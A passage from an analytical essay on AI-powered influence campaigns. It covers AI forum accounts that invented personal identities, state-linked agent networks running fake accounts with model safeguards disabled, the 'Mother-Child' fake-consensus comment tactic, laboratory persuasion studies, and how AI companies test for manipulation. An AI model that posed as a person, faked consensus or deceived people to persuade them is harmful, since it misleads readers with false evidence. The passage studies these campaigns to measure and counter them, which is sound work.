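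Jaidka and Ahmed instead studied what the accounts wrote, using an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 of them. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as being a trauma counsellor or an immigrant. In 46%, it referred to the identity of the user or of a group under discussion. It disagreed with or corrected the user in 93% of comments and conceded something in 73%, so it often did both. Compared with human counterarguments on the forum, the AI's comments were more adversarial, appealed to authority more often, and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience.

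This analysis can't show which tactics worked, because it didn't compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't. The archive also doesn't record which model wrote each comment or which of the three kinds it was. The invented identities are still worrying, because even a single account that falsely claims to have treated trauma patients gives readers false evidence as well as an argument.

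The experiment used 34 accounts on a live site, but it tested one-to-one persuasion. The accounts posted 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions, so at least 1,498 discussions contained only one each. Users almost never saw two of the accounts agree, and the published design included no attempt to fake a consensus, repeat a claim to the same person or push up a ranking.

### Agents that ran whole campaigns

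Networks of accounts that post AI-written text have existed for several years. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes over a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, replied to and retweeted one another, and promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites. Software for detecting AI-written text could not distinguish the accounts from human ones, but their coordinated behaviour revealed that they were fake.

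In 2026, operators reportedly handed much more of the work to AI agents. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 2026) reports that state-backed groups in Iran and China, and groups in Israel, built agents from Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating their posts, and that most of the operators had turned off the models' safeguards.

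According to the same report, the campaigns were crude but highly autonomous, though much of its account rests on officials who spoke anonymously. The autonomy doesn't show that the campaigns reached anyone, because an agent that opens an account, writes a post and schedules the next one without help may still have no readers.

One of the Israeli campaigns shows how much activity and reach can differ. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the investigation, cites a US official who said IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, had used agents to create thousands of accounts that responded to posts about Israel's coming election. The firm's co-founder, Maor Sellek, described the campaign differently, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation (2026). He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and put agents in charge of them, but only about 1,000 worked.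 The agents left comments to increase engagement, and he said they were not very successful.

Sellek described the work as defensive research and denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns, so he had a reason to play down the results. Still, his figures suggest that the number of accounts an operator buys can greatly overstate the number it can use. If nine accounts in ten don't work, each working account costs ten times the advertised price. The two versions also imply different levels of autonomy, because buying accounts is much easier than having agents create them.

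The agents' aim is also unclear. They posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which would make more sense as a test of the system or an attempt to make an argument angrier than as an effort to move opinion in one direction. Without knowing the aim, we can't say what would have counted as success.

Agents that run whole campaigns still seem to be unusual. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) says that Meta had not yet seen attackers use such agents at scale. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* followed Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found no major increase in their number, which stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The operators were mostly reusing old accounts and had halved their number of posts. If AI had simply led them to produce more, the numbers of accounts and posts should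 both have risen.

### Do more accounts bring a larger audience?

Every coordinated network that Meta describes in its August report used generative AI in some way, so we can't compare networks with and without it. But the networks used it for different things, and their followings vary widely. This table shows five of the networks.

| Where the network came from | Accounts and pages removed | Advertising | Followers of its Facebook pages | Followers of its Instagram accounts |
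|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, a commercial operation | 1,263 | $100 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | 38 | $21,400 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | None reported | None reported | 79,400 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 88 | None reported | None reported | 500 |
| Russia, using an invented research institute | 24 | $6,400 | 200 | 200 |

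The invented research institute used AI most elaborately. Its fictional analysts and journalists had AI-generated faces, biographies and research papers, and appeared in videos talking to the camera. The institute's network spent $6,400 on advertising but had at most about 400 followers, which is at least $16 per follower. The network from France and Spain spent about 11 cents per follower. It built audiences with patriotic advertisements and locally branded pages, then added political posts. Evidently, the quality of the fake people didn't limit the institute's audience.

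The commercial network from Israel most closely matches the mechanisms described in earlier sections. A few main accounts posed as local news sources, activists and religious organisations. Clusters of automated accounts then used AI to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts, so that the platform would show those posts to more people. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". It combines fake consensus with an attempt to influence a ranking, and is probably the clearest documented case of AI accounts doing both. Meta doesn't report how many real people the comments brought in, or whether anyone who read them changed their view of what others thought.

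Follower counts are an imperfect measure of reach, because some followers may be fake and others may never look at the posts. The Record reported that about 41,000 accounts followed an earlier Iranian network's fake Instagram personas, but real users hardly engaged with them. The Iranian network in the table seems to have done better. Meta called its reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The network's operators also asked well-known politicians and news outlets to collaborate on content, but none did.

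This appears to be the same Iranian campaign that worried officials in the New York Times investigation. Both descriptions mention fake Americans in large cities, anti-Republican memes, journalists tagged in posts and nearly 80,000 followers. The newspaper's sources said agents had generated the accounts, while Meta's case study says only that AI made some of the content. Either way, the 31 Instagram accounts averaged more than 2,500 followers each, which looks more like the result of running a few popular meme pages than a swarm.

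### What Anthropic saw from the other end

A platform usually notices a campaign after its posts appear, but an AI company may see the operators preparing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. It rates them on the six-point Breakout Scale, where 1 means the content stayed in one community on one platform.

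| Operation | What it produced or controlled | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets written to look like spontaneous comments | 1 |
| News sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles, about 70 sites and more than 320 X accounts | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
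| Pro-Russian media in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | 4 |

The highest-rated operation in this table had a radio station, while the one with 1,000 accounts was rated 2. Anthropic says that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that content spread furthest when state media distributed it. In OpenAI's cases from October, articles in established outlets also outperformed fake social media accounts.

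The ratings measure how widely content spread, not whether people believed it, and a higher rating doesn't reliably mean a larger audience. The Bangladeshi operation got a 3 because its videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them. A popular post on a single platform could have a much larger audience and a lower rating.

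Some measures of reach can also include an operation's own activity. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views, but its operators could set how many artificial views each target received, and they asked for a million for the prime minister's account. The French agency's X accounts had fake personas among their followers. A client who saw only the totals might have thought both campaigns were doing well.

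The operations varied in how much they left to AI. The Bangladeshi operator used one program to request fixed batches of stories and another to queue videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. These programs needed little supervision but didn't adapt to anyone. The most adaptive system in the report belonged to an operation linked to an Iranian opposition group. Its agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and talked to his contacts, who apparently didn't know that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This system was closely managed, with a committee of people approving content.

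Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it stopped several operations before they had time to find an audience. It also can't see content once operators take it elsewhere, so it relies on public sources to learn what happened next. We therefore can't infer from the low ratings how the same operations would have done if nobody had interfered.

### Two hundred thousand accounts

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts with suspected links to China, the largest number in any of the 2026 cases. Only about 200 of the accounts were posting about American AI and energy policy, claiming, for example, that data centres were raising household electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) notes that X gave no figures for reach or engagement and did not explain who ran the accounts or what the rest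 of them were doing.

The other 199,800 may have been dormant, selling followers or promoting something else. Meta describes an even larger group, about 575,000 accounts that someone mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were inactive, and Meta thinks the owners were ageing them for later use. Counting such accounts as participants in a campaign would overstate its size.

It is also unclear how much the 200 accounts relied on AI. OpenAI had earlier banned a separate group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images with the same message about electricity prices. The two groups could be connected, but a shared message doesn't establish that, especially since many Americans were making the same complaint. The accounts' effect on opinion is also very hard to isolate, because real electricity bills might fully explain any growth in opposition to data centres that summer.

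Renée DiResta, who used to analyse influence networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argues that evidence of a network's effort doesn't show that it had an impact. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026), she recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. They posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) got no likes. The most successful tweet got 31,303 likes, replies and other engagements.

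### Would better agents change this?

Few people dispute that AI has made campaigns cheaper to produce. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, written in October, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says that whether they influence public opinion is still an open question. The disagreement is mostly about what has limited campaigns so far.

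Sceptics think the main obstacle is getting people's attention. If 84% of tweets get no likes, posting ten times as many will mostly add more tweets with no likes. The 2026 cases generally support this view. The networks with the most accounts or the most elaborate fake people didn't reliably reach the most people, and the widest reach usually came from an existing outlet, paid advertising or a few popular pages.

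A low average doesn't rule out occasional large successes. Suppose each post has a 1 in 100,000 chance of spreading widely. An operator who makes 10,000 posts has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while one who makes a million is almost certain to have at least one and should expect about ten. Cheap production could then matter a great deal, even though nearly every post fails. This calculation assumes that each post's chance is independent of the others. But a million posts from accounts without followers may all fail for the same reason, and a platform that finds the network can remove them together.

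Others expect agents to get better at finding an audience as well as at writing. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told the New York Times that agents can look more like human users and that he expects agent-led campaigns to become more common, according to The Jerusalem Post. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system whose content "adapts in real-time and avoids detection", according to Vanderbilt University researchers quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Such documents can show what a company is trying to build, but they are poor evidence that it works, particularly if the company hopes to sell it.

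The strongest reason to expect change is that agents could do the slow work that earlier campaigns skipped. Most accounts in these cases were only months old or had few real relationships. An agent that spends a year answering questions in a gardening group might gain friends who would listen to its views on an election, but so far the cases offer little evidence on whether this works. Meta says its methods, which look for suspicious behaviour and technical traces, still catch AI-enabled networks, but it thinks the defenders' advantage will probably not last indefinitely.

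Meta can only report on the networks it catches, which could make campaigns in general look less successful than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns reach many people. If platforms catch 80% of the failures but only 25% of the successes, they will find 64 failures and 5 successes. About 7% of the campaigns they report will have succeeded, compared with 20% of all campaigns. Some real campaigns may have succeeded undetected, but that possibility isn't evidence that any did. The bias could also go the other way, because a campaign that reaches many people gives users, journalists and investigators more chances to notice it.

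The usual measures of reach may also miss the mechanisms that need many accounts. Suppose forty fake residents comment under the local newspaper's post about the meters. None of them has any followers and none of the comments gets a like, so by the standards in this section the campaign has failed completely. But the newspaper's post already has readers, so the fake accounts don't need followers of their own. Paul came to read the post, and he has now seen forty neighbours who seem to be angry.

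This works only if people see the comments, and many platforms move unpopular ones down the page, so the operator may need some accounts to like what the others write. Likes and followers therefore still matter, but they don't measure whether readers got a false idea of what the public thinks. IntelEye's agents also commented on other people's posts. Sellek rated the agents poorly, but he seems to have been judging engagement, and neither he nor the officials reported what readers of those comments concluded about Israeli opinion. The agents took both sides on Netanyahu, so their comments may not have made either side look like the majority.

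## What do laboratory measurements of AI persuasion leave out?

The forty fake residents under the newspaper's post may have changed what readers think, but nobody asked those readers. In laboratory experiments, researchers ask people what they think and compare those who talked to a persuasive chatbot with those who didn't, a comparison that hardly any study of a live campaign has managed. But these experiments nearly always study Marta's situation, and it isn't obvious how far their results apply to Paul's.

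### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Researchers recruit people through a website that pays them to take part in studies.
2. Each person rates how far they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100.
3. A computer randomly assigns some people to a chatbot with instructions to persuade them, and others to a control, such as a chat about an unrelated subject.
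4. Everyone rates the statement again.

The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings. Suppose both groups start at 40, the persuaded group ends at 52 and the control group ends at 42. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group moved 2 points without hearing any argument from the chatbot.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points, and the researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models, which implies that a message moved people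 about 7 points.

Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. The most persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

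### AI against people and advertisements

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of older models, up to Claude 3.7, and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Newer models have become more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI competed with five groups of people to change opinions on British policy issues.

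| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Most of the comments Paul read were a line long. If an operator's accounts have to write like ordinary residents, they may lose most of the advantage these experiments measured.

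Chatbots can also get people to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), 14,779 British adults talked to a chatbot and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The first experiment compared only 15 versions and the second only 8, so they could have missed a moderate relationship between the two. But the instruction to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly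 from people who did. A study that measures only opinions could therefore miss the effect of a campaign that gets existing supporters to speak up, and their signatures may be the part of the campaign that other people see.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from 2025 in experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average. Real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, with GPT and Gemini in between. (These figures count people who crossed into support, so they aren't comparable with the points on a 0-to-100 scale above.)

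In the same experiments, the advice to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, which casts some doubt on how generally the advice applies. The number of claims may matter much more for some models than for others.

### What the design keeps out

In a laboratory study, each participant hears from one source in one sitting and is paid for their attention. They see no crowd, no ranking determines what they see, and the researchers record only what the participant thinks or does. This design makes the effect of the conversation easier to isolate, but it removes most of what Paul encountered.

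| Mechanism | In the standard experiment |
|---|---|
| Fake consensus | Mostly absent. The chatbot can claim that other people agree, but the participant doesn't see them. |
| Vote manipulation | Absent. There are no votes, and nothing competes for a place on the page. |
| Repetition | Partly present. The chatbot can restate a claim during the conversation, but doesn't come back to it next week. |
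| Committed minority | Absent. The chatbot may refuse to give in, but there is no group for it to tip. |
| Agenda setting | Absent. The researchers choose the subject for everyone. |

This design can't measure agenda setting, which is influence over what people think about, because the researchers raise the same issue with both groups. People in the control group may have a conversation about something else, but they still rate the political statement. If a chatbot made people think about water meters more often, the effect wouldn't show up in an experiment that asked everyone about water meters.

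It is harder to say whether laboratory studies leave out repetition. People in *AI out-persuades expert humans* could take part in several sessions, but within each study every session was on a different issue. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, which is a lot of information but not repetition of a single claim. Baum and colleagues' attempt to measure accumulation shows that a proper test would need many participants. The multi-agent chat experiments include a small crowd, but only for one sitting and without votes or rankings.

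### When one person's treatment affects another

Adding a ranking to the experiment would create a new problem, **interference**, in which one participant's treatment affects another participant's outcome. Comparing two groups gives the full effect only if the treatment doesn't affect the control group.

Suppose the operator's accounts send messages to half the residents of Paul's town. The messages get people to vote on the forum, and the votes push complaints about the meters to the top of a page that everyone reads. Residents who got a message move 3 points against the meters. The others move 2 points, because they see the new ranking too. An experiment that compares the two groups would measure an effect of 1 point. But nobody would have moved without the campaign, so the total effect on the people who got messages is 3 points, and the average across the town is 2.5.

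The comparison subtracts whatever the two groups share:

reported effect = (message + ranking) − ranking = message

Interference can also make a campaign look more effective than it is, for example if the residents who didn't get messages notice the campaign and react against it.

| What happens | Moved by the campaign: people who got messages | Moved by the campaign: everyone else | Effect the comparison reports | Average across the town |
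|---|---|---|---|---|
| The messages affect only the people who get them | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The ranking changes for everyone | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Other residents react against the campaign | 2 | −3 | 5 | −0.5 |

The comparison reports the largest effect in the last row, where the campaign has done its own cause harm.

Competition for space causes a similar error. Suppose two posts would each get 50 of a page's 100 readers, and a fake vote for one changes the split to 60 and 40. Comparing the posts suggests that the vote added 20 readers, but it added only 10, and the rest of the gap is the 10 readers the other post lost. Experiments that boost some posts on a live site, as Glenski and Weninger's did on Reddit, can overstate the effect of a vote this way. The error in theirs was probably small, because they added one vote at a time and spread the votes over months.

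Interference is hardly a problem in the standard chatbot experiment, because the participants are strangers who never see one another's answers. The experiment would correctly find that the operator's message has an effect of 1 point, but it would miss the other 2 points because it has no ranking for the message to change. The study of Russia's 2016 campaign had the opposite problem, because its rankings and news coverage were real but could have affected both groups.

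Adding up individual results doesn't give the effect on a group when people respond to one another. If a chatbot persuades one resident to stop paying their water bill, whether this starts a cascade depends on the neighbours' thresholds for joining in. A laboratory study would report the same result whether or not a cascade followed, because it measures each resident separately.

### Why laboratory estimates can be too high

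Leaving out the crowd and the ranking could make estimates of AI's influence too low. Other features of the design probably push them up.

The most obvious omission is whether people would pay attention outside the laboratory. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median guess was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. These are guesses about videos, and their wide range suggests that the right discount is very uncertain.

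Getting people to talk to a chatbot at all is harder still. The researchers advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered people $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. Those who came through Meta also seemed less willing to engage than the paid survey participants.

People outside the laboratory may also be more suspicious. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that developers or users can instruct AI to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the change in their views. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no clear additional benefit.

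By contrast, people in the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues were equally persuaded whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human. People may care more about whether a speaker is trying to persuade them than about whether it is an AI. That would be bad for Paul, because forty accounts that seem to belong to people complaining about their own bills hide both the intention to persuade and the fact that software runs them.

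In these experiments, only the participant argues back. If the water company's chatbot talked to Marta the next day, it might undo much of what the first one did. The effects also shrink over time. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. We can't tell how much of this decline came from forgetting and how much from hearing the other side. Even so, 1.9 points from a single conversation could matter in a close election if enough people had the conversation.

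### How many people does it reach?

Suppose a chatbot moves 10,000 people by 10 points each, and a campaign that pushes a story up a ranking moves 5 million people by 0.2 points each. Multiplying people by points gives a total effect of 100,000 for the chatbot and 1,000,000 for the campaign. The chatbot has a tenth of the campaign's total effect, even though it is fifty times as persuasive per person.

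In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

The evidence in this area fits his argument. In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the most persuasive model had an effect of 18.7 percentage points and the least persuasive 11.8, a ratio of 1.6. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the best combination was 1.7 times as persuasive as the average. Laboratory studies measure these differences in persuasiveness but leave out reach, which varies far more. Most of the tweets that DiResta describes, for example, got no likes.

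Showing a message to 5 million people achieves nothing if the message has no effect, but a very small effect is extremely hard to tell from none. Suppose people's final answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after researchers adjust for their first answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, an experiment needs about 35 people in each group. For a 0.2-point effect, it needs about 88,000 in each group, and the two groups together would be more than twice the size of Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments combined. The standard experiment, which is good at finding large effects on a few people, would therefore usually miss small effects on millions.

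Estimates of the cost of persuasion depend heavily on reach and on how much of the laboratory effect remains in real life. Chen and colleagues estimated that changing one person's position costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advertisement. But they assumed that the chatbot keeps all of its laboratory effect outside the survey and that the video keeps only 1%, the lowest of the experts' guesses. With the median guess of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot.

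They also calculate that showing their Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed votes. That could decide a close election, but it would require advertising to half the country's adults. An operator who gets a story onto a trending list doesn't have to recruit anyone, because the list already has an audience. Chatbots could need less recruitment as more people choose to ask them about politics.

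Both papers by Chen and his co-authors mention flooding social media as a separate route that they didn't test. The 2026 paper suggests flooding could have similar effects at a much larger scale. The reports on live campaigns give reason to doubt that flooding alone reaches many people, so the larger scale is only a possibility.

### How AI companies test for manipulation

AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they look for before releasing a model, but their early tests of persuasion were limited. According to Chen and colleagues (2025), OpenAI rated its o1 model's persuasion risk mainly by asking people how persuasive its messages seemed, which is a poor guide to whether messages change anyone's mind. Anthropic's 2024 test asked people for their opinion before and after they read an argument, but each person read only one.

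Google now has the most detailed published tests among the companies discussed here. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as a type of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company sets a threshold for each and tests whether a new model is close to it. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition of harmful manipulation that Google introduced, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory.

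*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, and each participant exchanged at least five messages with the model. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques; in another, they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, including with money.

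The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the studies measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. They would probably have found larger effects if the control group had chatted about something unrelated instead. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often didn't consistently make it more successful.

These tests go further than most by covering several countries and measuring behaviour, but each still involves one person and one model in one sitting. Akbulut and colleagues treat small harms to individuals as a warning sign because they may add up to a large harm to society. That is reasonable when each person responds separately. But when people respond to a ranking or to one another, a model that does poorly on this test could still be very useful for a campaign with many accounts.

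OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead rely on rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators rather than as a core risk.

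Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions, including that the harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A campaign that shifts a town's opinion over several months would probably not meet that condition, though OpenAI doesn't say whether this is why it stopped tracking persuasion.

OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework's definition of harmful manipulation explicitly includes influence operations and other coordinated campaigns. The framework sets risk levels for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats but not for manipulation, and it describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often deals with the risks of manipulation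 better than testing a model beforehand.

A test of the model alone can't show whether forty accounts can fool a town, because that also depends on the accounts, the platform and the town. But some of the abilities agents would need can be tested in advance, such as keeping forty identities consistent for a month. The published frameworks from Google and OpenAI don't describe such a test for manipulation.

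AI companies' monitoring also has gaps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models for different parts of the work, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. If the operators run an open model on their own computers, as the Iranian and Chinese groups in the New York Times investigation reportedly did, the model's developer may see none of it.

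## How could influence across a network be measured?

In the last section's example, the operator's campaign moved the average resident by 2.5 points, but an experiment that compared residents who got messages with neighbours who didn't would have found an effect of only 1 point. To measure the rest, researchers need to compare the town with somewhere the campaign didn't reach. They could use other towns, copies of an artificial platform, a simulation, or the same town after the accounts are gone.

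| Design | What it can measure | Main cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the campaign in some towns and not others | The full effect on a town | Many towns | How much came from the messages and how much from neighbours or rankings |
| Also vary who gets messages within each town | Both parts separately | Even more towns | Effects that spread between towns |
| Run copies of a mock platform | The effect of one signal, such as a vote count | Building the platform and recruiting groups | Whether people respond the same way in ordinary life |
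| Simulate the users | What follows from assumptions about users | Computing | Whether the assumptions are true |
| Study a real campaign and its removal | How a real campaign spread, and possibly its effect | Access to platform data | Campaigns that nobody caught |

### Why the number of towns matters

Researchers usually deal with interference by randomising whole groups that don't affect one another. A researcher could toss a coin for each town, run the campaign in the towns that come up heads, and survey residents in every town.

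The difficulty is that opinion in a town can shift for reasons that affect everyone there, such as a burst water main. Interviewing more residents gives a more precise measure of the shift but doesn't reveal whether the campaign or the burst main caused it. Only more towns can average such events out. With equal numbers of towns with and without the campaign, the uncertainty in the comparison is:

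standard error = √[2 × (B² ÷ towns on each side + W² ÷ people on each side)]

B is how much towns differ from one another for reasons unrelated to the experiment, and W is how much people differ within a town. Suppose B is 2 points and W is 15. The last column shows the smallest effect that the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting. The figure for ten towns is slightly optimistic.

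| Towns | People surveyed in each | Total people | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.58 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.27 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.03 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.4 points |

Spreading 1,000 interviews over 100 towns works better than doing 100,000 in ten. Detecting a shift of 0.2 points would take about 3,100 towns, even if the researchers surveyed every resident.

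In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people for a game about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Participants saw statements from neighbouring positions in a five-by-five grid, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and reworded it for the next round. After eight rounds, opinions were less divided in a network of people and AI agents, which scored 0.20 on a polarisation index, than in a network of people alone, which scored 0.45.

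But the researchers ran each of these networks only once, so 300 people produced one observation of each kind. They ran a version with only AI agents 21 times, and the margin of error they report implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If networks that include people vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance. The shape-describing game by Chen and colleagues has the same weakness.

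### Separating messages from spillover

Randomising towns would reveal the 2.5-point average effect but not where it came from. In 2008, Hudgens and Halloran set out a framework for **two-stage randomisation**, which can separate the parts. Researchers first assign each town a share of residents who will get messages, which can be zero, then choose those residents at random. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes the four effects that Hudgens and Halloran define. Here they are for the earlier example, where half the residents in campaign towns get messages:

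| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | People with and without messages in campaign towns | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Indirect, or spillover | People without messages in campaign towns and people in towns with no campaign | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total | People with messages and people in towns with no campaign | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Overall | Everyone in campaign towns and everyone in towns with no campaign | 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 |

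Public health researchers already use this design. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, randomly assigned each village a "dosage", the share of households that would get the programme, and then chose the households. An influence experiment could use several dosages to test whether spillover grows steadily with the share of people reached or jumps once that share passes a threshold.

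The design assumes that nothing spreads between towns, which fails if a national newspaper picks up the story. It also assumes that only the share of residents who get messages matters, not which residents get them. Without an assumption like this, there are too many possibilities to study. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) points out that each person in a group of N could have 2ᴺ different outcomes, which is over a million for 20 residents. But the majority illusion shows that reaching the two best-connected residents can have a very different effect from reaching two others.

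Many online networks also don't divide neatly into separate groups like towns. If Paul's group consists of his own contacts, it overlaps with the groups of everyone he knows, so researchers can't give the groups different dosages. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* raises this problem for networks of people who use drugs.

The direct effect can even have the wrong sign when outcomes are contagious, as *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (2018) shows for diseases. The same could happen with rumours. Suppose residents live in pairs, and each has a 20% chance of believing a false story from their own feed. Believers tell their neighbour, who then has a 50% chance of believing it. A warning cuts these chances only slightly, to 18% and 45%, but it stops people passing the story on.

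If nobody is warned, 28% of people believe the story. If researchers warn exactly one person in each pair, 25% of the warned people believe it, compared with 20% of the others. The warning helps both groups, but it looks harmful because only the unwarned people have a warned neighbour. Tossing a separate coin for each person to decide whom to warn corrects the sign in this example, with 22% of warned people believing the story, compared with 24% of the others.

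### Copies of one mock platform

Researchers can't easily find 100 similar towns, but they can make 100 copies of the same forum, as the music-market experiment did with its eight "worlds". Suppose they build a forum about the water meters, fill it with the same ordinary posts, and randomly assign each copy to one of six versions:

| Version | What the operator's accounts do |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
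| B | One account posts one complaint |
| C | One account posts ten complaints |
| D | Ten accounts post the same ten complaints, one each |
| E | Ten fake votes raise a post's visible score but not its position |
| F | Ten fake votes raise a post's position, but the site hides the score |

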